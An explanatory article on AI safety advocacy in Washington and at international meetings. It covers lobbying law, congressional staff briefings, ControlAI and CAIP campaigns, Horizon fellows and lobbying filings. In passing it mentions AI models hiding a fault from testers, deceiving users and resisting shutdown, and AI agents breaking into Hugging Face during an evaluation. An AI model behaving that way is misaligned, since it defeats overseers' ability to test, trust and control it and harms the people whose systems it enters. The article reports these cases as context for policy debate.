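# AI safety advocacy in Washington and at international AI meetings: channels and influence

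## Who advocates, whom they address and what counts as influence

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. Part of this work is lobbying in the legal sense, but much of it is briefing congressional staff, testifying at hearings, publishing research, paying for election advertising and attending international meetings. Since 2023, advocates have concentrated on Washington, D.C., and on a series of international summits and UN talks.

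By the end of 2026, AI risk had become a major issue in US politics. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, and several bills to regulate advanced AI were circulating in Congress. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, the Associated Press (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, and President Donald Trump still objected to anything that might slow the industry. It is hard to say how much of this attention advocates brought about, partly because people who argue about it mean different things by "influence".

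### Three kinds of advocate

Some researchers speak only for themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the race to build superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, said in the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Russell and others had testified in the Senate as early as 2023, though Silverman may be right about most politicians.

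Experts who act together in this way form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of specialists with recognised expertise who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied the idea to AI researchers. Such a community tends to persuade when the issue is uncertain and prominent, its members can reach decision-makers and have respected data, the policy process is still at an early or technical stage, and the community is more united than its rivals. Belfield expected AI researchers to have less opportunity to influence policy as the subject became more partisan.

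The researchers are not united either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training of the most advanced systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe how researchers in AI ethics objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and overlooked harms the industry was already causing.

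Safety groups are non-profit organisations whose main aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. They ask for very different things: the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits of the leading developers, while the group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development and modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In the essay *the flood*, Leicht complains that the Washington field consists of a few organisations with a narrow range of tactics and every incentive to protect their own areas of influence.

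Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also ask for safety rules. Anthropic has cited the US regulators of aviation and of food and drugs as examples to follow, and Google has suggested an industry standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Their support weakens as proposals become more specific. According to the Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*, Anthropic supported California's law, but no laboratory had otherwise fully backed any of the big state or federal proposals by September 2026. Companies' positions also change. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulation of powerful models, had softened that position by mid-2025, and agreed in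 September 2026 that development should slow down.

The categories overlap. Coxon worked for a developer until the week he became a public critic. Anthropic backs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation and whose network also spends on elections. Yet in November 2026 a coalition that included Irreplaceable's education fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington non-profit, sued Anthropic and four other developers to block their work on new models (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). Claims about what "the safety movement" wants are therefore usually false for some of its members.

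People also disagree about whether AI developers should take part in policymaking at all. In Chalfant's *Debatable* (2026), Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argued that AI companies should be regulated but should not write the regulations. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied in effect that officials know too little about the technology to write workable rules without the companies. Both can be right, because a government may need a company's technical knowledge and still have good reason to distrust the rules it drafts.

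Most of these advocates face opponents who think the risks are exaggerated or the rules are worse than the risks. These opponents include Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump; and Leading the Future, a political spending network whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts six camps in all and separates safety advocates from "AI populists", who care more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. A popular campaign-money tracker labels both groups "pro-safety", which makes the safety camp look larger than it is.

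### Where advocates take their case

Advocates in Washington usually start with a member's office, where the aide who handles technology also covers a dozen other subjects. One member can introduce a bill, but most bills die in committee. The committee's chair largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, so committees attract the better-resourced advocates. For example, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI remained the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Committee leaders also protect their jurisdiction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that some incoming House committee leaders were working against a proposed select panel on AI because it would cut into theirs.

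Floor leaders, meaning the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader, control what comes to a vote of the full chamber. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House had one week left in session before the elections. Advocates who have the support of dozens of members but not of the leadership can wait a long time for a vote.

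The White House matters because a president can veto bills and act without Congress, though a successor can undo what a president does alone. Trump rescinded his predecessor's 2023 order on AI soon after he returned to office, according to Republic World's *Tech Leaders Urge AI Oversight As Washington Divides On Regulation*. Agencies matter because they write the details. Several of the 2026 proposals would have the Commerce Department and its standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, license auditors or draft technical guidelines.

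International meetings have no legislature to lobby, so advocates work through official summits, research conferences and UN bodies. The host government of a summit sets the agenda and guest list and circulates the draft declaration, so advocates try to reach its officials months ahead. Research conferences influence policy more slowly, through statements and research programmes that officials later borrow. Belfield describes two, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The second produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, and more than a dozen other sets followed. UN bodies let advocates sit alongside diplomats, but they often decide only by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty.

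### What the law treats as lobbying

In everyday speech, lobbying means any attempt to sway a politician. US law defines it more narrowly, in one way for public disclosure and in another for tax.

The disclosure rules come from the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (govinfo, *Title 2—The Congress*). The Act defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, rules, executive orders or other policy. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, committee staff and White House staff. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation must register once a paid employee makes more than one such contact and spends at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over three months, unless the organisation's lobbying costs stay at or below $16,000 a quarter.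 Committee testimony and written answers to an official's request for specific information are exempt. The filings also omit people, such as professors, who speak to officials at their own expense and only for themselves.

A 501(c)(3) organisation is a non-profit, such as a charity or research institute, whose donors can deduct their gifts. It may lobby only within limits, and the IRS, the federal tax agency, warns in *Lobbying* (2023) that an organisation that lobbies too much risks its tax status. It may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation, which the law calls a social welfare group, may lobby for its cause without a cap, but its donors get no deduction. The public generally does not learn who the large donors of either kind are, as Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Advocates often run one of each. A super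 PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

Suppose a researcher at a 501(c)(3) shows a Senate aide an experiment in which an AI model hid a fault from the people testing it. She explains the result but doesn't mention any legislation or take a position on it. For charities that have opted for a spending-based limit on lobbying, the federal tax regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* treats a message to an official as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it, so her briefing doesn't count. If a colleague asks the same aide the next day to have the senator support a pending bill on AI audits, that request is direct lobbying, even if the conversation is short.

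Lobbying records cover only part of advocacy. Under an exception for nonpartisan analysis, a charity's report may take a side on a bill without counting as lobbying under tax law, provided that it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion and does not directly urge them to act. Alliance for Justice, in *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules*, recommends the exception to non-profits as a way to do more advocacy while recording less lobbying. Tax law and disclosure law also classify some acts differently. Volunteering testimony against a bill is lobbying under tax law but exempt under disclosure law, while a private letter to a covered official about a draft federal rule is lobbying only under disclosure law. Disclosure law also treats research prepared for use in lobbying contacts as a lobbying activity, so the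 briefing above could count toward the researcher's 20 percent if she carried it out in support of her colleague's request.

Much of that lobbying concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. California requires AI companies to report safety incidents within 15 days. If Congress set a national deadline of 30 days and fully preempted state rules, California's stricter deadline would no longer apply. Under floor preemption, the federal law would override only weaker state rules, such as a 60-day deadline, and California's would remain in force. Supporters of full preemption say that a patchwork of state laws raises costs and slows innovation, while critics say that full preemption would remove stronger protections some states have already adopted. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes both positions and reports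 that the Senate rejected an earlier, broad preemption proposal by 99 votes to 1.

### Four levels of influence

Claims about influence are easier to check when people specify which of four things happened. Access means a decision-maker heard the advocate. Agenda means the decision-maker took up the issue. Text means the advocate's wording entered an official document. Outcome means somebody with power decided or did something differently as a result.

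Suppose a researcher wants Congress to make independent safety audits compulsory for frontier developers. In February she gains access through a half-hour meeting with a senator's technology aide, which she can truthfully report to her funders. In May the idea reaches the agenda when the senator asks about audits at a hearing and the committee adds the subject to its work plan. In September she reaches the text of a draft bill, whose section on yearly audits contains her definition of an independent auditor as one who owns no shares in the developer and sells it no other services.

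The committee then amends the bill to let developers choose their own auditors and to narrow her definition to a ban on owning shares. Congress passes the bill and the president signs it, but nothing happens for eighteen months because the agency in charge has no budget to license anyone. Eventually the agency issues rules, auditors examine a developer's records, and the agency fines a company that refused to hand over its test results. The fine is the first outcome, because the company would not have faced it without the law. It does not show whether the audits make a dangerous model less likely.

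Advocacy efforts have stalled at every stage of this process. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group published a report recommending at least $32 billion of spending on AI development and safeguards over three years. This was a success for those who wanted AI on the agenda, but Republic World reported "little follow-up". At the UN, researchers helped persuade the states party to a convention on conventional weapons to agree in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They talked to diplomats in person, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter. There was still no ban when Belfield reviewed the effort seven years later. A law in force can also fall short of its aim. California's reporting rule did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the agents were in an evaluation phase at the time.

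Opponents of a bill can also influence it, but this is harder to see because there is little record of clauses that never made it in. The Hindustan Times credits Leading the Future and other opponents with keeping penalties and liability in the California and New York laws lower than they would otherwise have been.

### The counterfactual problem

Suppose the researcher's audit law passes unchanged. She cannot claim credit for it until she can say what would have happened without her. An accountants' association may have proposed the same clause, or the senator may have already wanted audits and agreed to the meeting for that reason. In the second case, access and agenda would occur together although neither caused the other. This counterfactual problem applies separately at each level of influence. Evidence that a meeting put audits on the agenda is not evidence that it also changed the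 wording or won the vote.

In the autumn of 2026, dozens of lawmakers were promoting AI proposals in the days after Coxon's resignation, but it is hard to tell how much he influenced them. The attack on Hugging Face had come two months before, an election was near, and the chief executives of several developers were themselves calling for a slower pace. Some of the proposals also came too early for him to have prompted them. Two House bills dated from July, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, before Coxon spoke out. Coxon may well have added urgency to a debate that had already begun. It is also hard to tell how much advocacy affects election results. Gage reports that every candidate whom two populist super PACs targeted in the general election lost, but cautions that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House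 seats.

Checking dates in this way is the simplest form of process tracing, a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. The investigator lists the steps that must have occurred if the claim is true, looks for dated evidence of each, and then asks whether a rival explanation fits that evidence equally well. For the audit law, the claim fails unless the researcher's memo is older than the draft. Political scientists call this a hoop test. Passing it doesn't prove the claim, because many other memos were older too. Stronger evidence would be an email in which the aide pastes the researcher's unusual definition of independence into the draft, when no other group had used it. Looking for such an email is a smoking-gun test. Finding it would strongly support the claim, but failing to find it would prove little, because much congressional drafting stays private. Even the email would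 establish only where the wording came from. To show that the wording changed the outcome, the investigator would need evidence that the bill would otherwise have passed in a different form or not at all.

| Kind of evidence | Level it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts by advocates and congressional staff | Access; agenda where independent accounts agree | Both sides may exaggerate or keep quiet |
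| Lobbying filings and grant records | Attempts at access | How officials responded |
| Election spending and results | Access, through who holds office | Whether the money or the national mood decided the race |
| Experiments on legislators | Access and agenda, with a comparison group | Whether a reply or a stated opinion leads to a vote |
| Case histories that use process tracing | Text; outcome in well-documented cases | Private drafting and rival causes |
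| Comparison of summit texts with later conduct | Outcome | Whether governments and companies would have acted anyway |

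## What advocates and congressional staff say about meetings, briefings and placements

Most direct advocacy in Congress takes place in half-hour meetings with staff. These meetings seldom leave a public record, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the advocates who asked for them. Staff rarely give their side, though political scientists have surveyed some senior aides. The accounts agree fairly well about how a meeting goes, but they are much less useful for judging whether it changed anything.

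### Inside a staff meeting

In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) advises AI researchers who are new to advocacy to start by looking up their own representatives and checking whether any of them sit on a relevant committee, then to phone or email the office and ask for the aide who handles technology. Reading the pending bills, deciding what to ask for and having the conversation should take several hours in all.

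A committee seat matters because that office may soon have to amend or vote on an AI bill. Staff also put constituents first, so an address in the district matters too. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a survey of senior aides in which over 80 percent called constituents' opinions or messages extremely or very important to the advice they gave. Some of those aides said in interviews that offices generally log every call, letter and email in a database, count the messages for and against a bill, and often use the count when advising the member how to vote.

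National groups therefore try to bring constituents with them. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied for mandatory safety rules until it closed in 2025, had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that congressional offices asked pointed questions about which part of the public CAIP represented, and that it lost credibility when it had no good answer. CAIP recruited student AI safety groups from around the country partly for this reason.

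The visitor brings a short memo, which ethanelasky recommends keeping to between half a page and three pages. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* includes a four-page document for volunteers to leave behind. It covers who is worried about AI, how fast the systems are improving, how some have misbehaved and what the government could do under its existing national security powers. His one-page *Cheat Sheet* gives visitors statistics to quote and replies to common objections, such as that the concerns sound like science fiction, and is for their own use.

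Some groups also demonstrate the risks. In February 2025 CAIP brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to show staff interactive examples, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour touring them. Demonstrations may help because many listeners lack the basic facts. García Martínez, who leads UK parliamentary work for ControlAI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. ControlAI is a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. García Martínez also quotes an advocate in Washington who met a member of Congress unaware that the inner workings of language models are hard to interpret.

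The advocate then makes a request. A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what they could do about the problem, and she has since raised next steps earlier. A useful request is something that the particular office can do, such as asking a question at a hearing, changing a clause or adding the member's name to a bill. Aides often ask what other groups think of the idea. According to Green-Lowe, this was one of the most common questions CAIP heard, because most offices only want to support a bill with a good chance of passing.

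Advocates put a lot of weight on building relationships beyond the meeting itself. García Martínez describes a short meeting that was already running late when the MP offered to fetch coffee. She declined because of the queue, but her colleague accepted, and she spent the next five minutes wishing the colleague had declined too. The colleague later explained that people who can't spare time for a coffee look as if they have come to sell something and leave. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) ran happy hours and panels on subjects such as AI and music, mainly to meet staff who would not otherwise have heard of it. Conferences also give advocates a chance to meet policymakers, on a larger scale. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a two-day event in Washington that brought together over 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists.

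### What staff can decide

The technology aide can decide whether to take the meeting, what to pass on and how to describe it. Some aides write bills or amendments themselves. The legislative director, who runs the office's legislative work, and the chief of staff rank above these aides. The two usually weigh what the office has heard from constituents, interest groups and experts, then recommend that the member vote for a bill, oppose it or issue a statement. Only the member can cast the vote, sponsor a bill or take a public position.

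Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite a study by Montgomery and Nyhan, who found that House members who exchange more senior staff behave more alike than otherwise expected. This suggests that aides have some influence of their own, beyond carrying out the member's wishes. An advocate who convinces an aide may have gained a good deal, but still cannot count the member as a supporter.

### How often meetings lead to public support

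ControlAI publishes unusually detailed numbers about its briefings. In the UK it asks parliamentarians to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI. Signatories call superintelligence a threat to national and global security and ask the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. García Martínez gives figures up to February 2026, and lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, gives figures up to May. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, produced the second assessment and declare the conflict of interest.

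| | UK, to February 2026 | UK, to May 2026 | US, about nine months to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approached | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Met | 126 parliamentarians, plus 14 meetings with staff only | More than 160 meetings | 18 members of Congress; staff at more than 90 offices |
| Publicly supportive | More than 100 | 125 | No figure |
| Supporters divided by parliamentarians met or meetings held | About 79% | About 78% | Cannot be computed |
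| Reported conversion rate among politicians who were not yet supporters | No figure | About 48.5% | No figure |

The 78 and 79 percent figures overstate the success of meetings because they include people who signed without one. The 48.5 percent rate excludes them. At that rate, 160 meetings would have produced only about 78 signatures, even if all had been with politicians who did not yet support the campaign, so roughly 47 of the 125 must have come some other way. García Martínez says that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, who began to introduce their colleagues. Email seems to have contributed less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 messages, and lgonza credits these with five to ten signatures, which works out to at least a thousand messages per signature.

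ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament and reached out as widely as it could, but neither account includes the number that would help most, which is how many people it approached. If it wrote to 1,000 parliamentarians to get 126 meetings, about one in eight agreed to meet. Those who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email, so a conversion rate of one in two would not apply to the rest of Parliament.

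The claim that this was one of the fastest campaigns in recent British politics also depends on how one counts. lgonza counts from December 2024, which gives sixteen months and nearly eight signatures a month. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which lowers the rate to about six. One of the eight campaigns in lgonza's comparison, the People's Pledge for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI took longer to sign up roughly half as many MPs, since about half of its 93 supporters at Westminster were in the House of Lords. The People's Pledge had an easier start, though, because 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum.

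More than a hundred politicians signed a statement that many people had expected nobody to sign. Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI early on that the word "extinction" would put everyone off. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment drafted with ControlAI's input that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. García Martínez names other causes of the growing interest, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

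ControlAI also reached mostly backbenchers, who have little power over government policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza notes that the comparison is uneven because ControlAI concentrated on Parliament.

ControlAI's British numbers are a poor guide to Washington. In the UK, nine out of ten first briefings were with the politician in person, perhaps because British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff. In the US, ControlAI met staff at more than 90 offices but only 18 members of Congress, and an aide cannot sign for the member. ControlAI now reports over 100 US briefings and more than 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials, but these figures measure only contact. Torres's *Cheat Sheet* mistakenly describes ControlAI's 140 British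 briefings as "congressional".

Advocates disagree about how blunt to be. Green-Lowe found that when CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional staff, it got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. When it talked about compulsory security audits, staff invited it back. ControlAI's experience seems to contradict this, but the British statement calls for regulation that the government had already promised, and a ban is a much bigger request. A frightening description of the risk may be acceptable when the request is modest. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by another advocate, argues that people find the extinction argument hard to act on. It cites a five-country survey in which public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The survey covers the public rather than legislators, though, and the essay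 acknowledges that ControlAI persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians.

### Changes to bills that outsiders cannot check

In May 2025, Green-Lowe reported that CAIP, then almost two years old, had held 406 congressional meetings and that three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills. None of the three bills passed, but the edits would, for example, have given a safety office more power or kept its officials financially independent. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would break Washington's norms.

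If he is right, CAIP influenced text in three cases, but outsiders cannot compare the drafts or check whether another group proposed the same edits. He also says that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. CAIP's 406 meetings over nearly eight quarters come to a little over 50 a quarter, so either he meant a few dozen key aides or the meetings were less regular than he suggests.

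Other claims by Green-Lowe are easier to test. Three offices quoted CAIP's support in press releases for their bills. CAIP also endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican who had pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, and Green-Lowe says the letter echoed wording from CAIP's candidate survey. Comparing the two documents would test this, but shared wording would prove little about CAIP's influence if other groups were using the same phrases.

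Green-Lowe was writing to raise money for CAIP, which needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left. He had sized the team in 2024 to fit the funding that then seemed available, but CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025, and eight funders whom he names turned it down or did not reply. None gave him a specific criticism. Some said that other projects looked more promising, others that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety, and others that they had heard CAIP was not a good use of money. He believed that CAIP's reputation had "quietly plummeted" without good reason and that funders undervalue advocacy compared with research. The appeal failed, and CAIP announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down.

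His explanation may be right, but it is only his side of the story. He also describes a founding team with no political experience, most of whom left within months, and a period when he did several jobs at once. A reader who worked in government relations suggested that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their donors had made the donors nervous. Another suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP. A simpler reason may also be lack of evidence, since the funders had little more to go on than anyone else: many meetings and three successes that CAIP had to keep confidential.

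Confidentiality causes the same problem in a more recent case. In November 2026 ethanelasky attended Takeoff, a conference in Washington, and left worried about proposals for independent verification organisations, private evaluators that the government would license to check AI systems. People involved in writing a bill had described draft conditions that could exclude METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and similar groups such as Apollo and Transluce. One condition would admit only for-profit companies. Another would stop evaluators from hiring anyone who had recently left a frontier developer, and a third would bar them from taking money from funders with ties to developers. The third could rule out groups funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy, because he invested early in Anthropic.

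ethanelasky had no documents to share, only conversations, and could not say with whom. The conference used the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not identify the speaker. Without a second source, the claim is a rumour about text that may never appear in a bill. It also supports the post's main argument, which is that researchers should go and talk to staff before the wording is final. It is plausible all the same, and a published draft could confirm it. Two of the conditions also have an obvious defence. Rules on recent employment and outside money are ordinary ways to keep auditors independent, even if in this case they would exclude some of the most experienced ones.

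### Successes without a comparison group

Advocates have good reasons to write about their successes rather than the offices that ignored them, since they need donors, volunteers and further meetings. Encode, an advocacy group that works in Washington and several states, lists its recent wins on its website. It says it helped pass AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that it built and runs the coalition that defeated attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. Some of this is on the public record, such as its formal sponsorship of the California law. But a list of wins leaves out failed campaigns, so readers can't tell from it how often Encode succeeds.

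It is also unclear how much Encode mattered. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against broad preemption, so the proposal would have failed even without most of its opponents. The coalition may have helped create that margin, or many senators may have had their own reasons to protect state laws. Andrea writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group's work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI's people did testify there, which shows that the group had access, but the committee might have held the hearings anyway.

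Answering that question would require comparing the offices that advocates briefed with similar offices that they did not. Nobody who reports these meetings has done this. Choosing the comparison offices afterwards would not be enough, because offices that accept a briefing may already be interested. Tests that randomly assign which legislators hear from an advocate avoid this problem.

### Fellows inside congressional offices

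Outside organisations can also pay for experts to work in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, recruits people with technical knowledge, pays their salaries and places them as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this. A fellow in a congressional office works under its senior staff and may help draft bills and explain technology to the member. Sometimes the office then hires the fellow, as the Senate Commerce Committee did. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to encourage donations, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, so Horizon's influence could last well beyond a fellowship.

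Critics see these placements as a way for wealthy donors to buy influence over legislation. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon 2023) reported that Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI. A fourth fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal. The money came from Open Philanthropy, which is largely financed by Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

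Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this network would draw Congress away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought the licensing rules some of its experts favoured would protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Stretton therefore thought fellows should not draft laws on AI. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from.

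Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its money still came from that group. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the group had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Senator Heinrich's office said he made the decisions and senior aides supervised the fellow. Senator Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

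Some of this reply is hard to reconcile with a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's supporters can also point out that it was following an established practice. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that Google and Microsoft partly funded other AI fellows in Congress through a science non-profit. But if the objection is that donors with an interest in a law should not pay the people who help to write it, the companies' funding adds to the problem.

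The Politico article is good evidence of access. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI, which most advocates could not do. The article identifies no clause that a fellow wrote to suit a funder and no decision that would have gone differently without a fellow. There may have been none, or the offices may have been unwilling to discuss them. Blumenthal's spokesperson refused to say whether the senator's fellow was working on his licensing plan. The offices with fellows also differ from others because a senator who already leads on AI has more reason to want an AI fellow. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) went further than Bordelon's evidence in describing the network as "covertly wielding influence", although Horizon's own website listed several of the fellows.

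### What senior staff told political scientists

The survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues helps test the advocates' stories, although it dates from August 2016 and included no questions about AI. The researchers emailed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in every congressional office and received 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent. Democrats were somewhat overrepresented, but the sample otherwise resembled senior staff as a whole.

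The aides said that constituents mattered most, yet they were bad at judging what constituents wanted. The researchers asked them to estimate local support for five policies and compared their answers with estimates from large opinion polls. Ninety-one percent of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Aides with more years in Congress were no more accurate. The more aides relied on business and conservative groups relative to mass-membership liberal ones, the less accurate they tended to be, though the survey could not show that the groups caused the errors. Aides can sincerely put constituents first and still misjudge them, so staff accounts of their own priorities need checking too.

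The researchers also ran an experiment in which they asked each aide to imagine receiving letters about a bill, and varied at random who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides thought the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' views. The share fell to 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a non-profit citizens' group. Each group had only 17 to 36 aides, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. Still, the result should worry advocates who rely on mass emails, because aides may see a thousand messages sent through a safety group's website mainly as evidence of a long mailing list.

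A second experiment tested whether donors change aides' minds. Aides are unlikely to admit this directly, so the researchers asked indirectly. Half of the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or a staffer from the other party, and reported how many had given them a new perspective on a policy, without saying which. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had given money to the member's campaign. Their average count was about 0.45 higher, which implies that about 45 percent of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor group. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 100 percent. The experiment is weak evidence that donors have an advantage over a charity that cannot legally contribute to campaigns.

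The aides' own opinions may matter more for advocates who have no money to give. On each of the five policies, aides who favoured it estimated local support 17 to 36 percentage points higher than aides who opposed it did. If a briefing convinces an aide that AI is dangerous, the aide might therefore also believe that the district wants action, and tell the member so.

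## What lobbying filings and grant records show

Advocates' accounts of their own meetings are hard to check. Lobbying reports are easier to check because registered organisations must tell Congress every quarter how much they spent and what they lobbied about, and anyone can read the reports online. The reports show that AI companies spend far more on federal lobbying than safety groups do, but are much less useful for judging what the money achieved.

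### What a quarterly report contains

An organisation whose own employees lobby reports its lobbying expenses. In April, for example, Nvidia (2026) reported $1,290,000 for the first quarter. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, stating its income from that client. In a January report, BGR Government Affairs (2026) stated an income of $120,000 from one client. Both kinds of report list the lobbyists, the issues they raised and the government bodies they contacted.

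According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Anthropic's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2026 listed the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, the export controls in the AI Overwatch Act and a bill to make data centre developers pay for their own electricity. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models and safety oversight, and reported contacting the Commerce and State Departments, among other bodies.

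Lobbyists do not have to disclose which officials they met or what they asked for. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, a company that lists a bill may support it, oppose it or want to change one clause. Readers have to work out the company's position from its public statements, if it has made any.

Lobbyists also don't have to split the total they report by issue. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) estimated that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025. Its analysts counted the whole fee from any report that contained a keyword such as "robotics" or "smart glasses", even if the lobbyist spent most of the quarter on taxes.

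Companies can also choose which definition of lobbying to use. Anthropic and OpenAI use the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition, while Nvidia uses the tax code's. The tax code's definition also covers state legislation and appeals to the public, but it covers fewer contacts with executive branch officials. Nvidia's total is therefore not strictly comparable with the other two.

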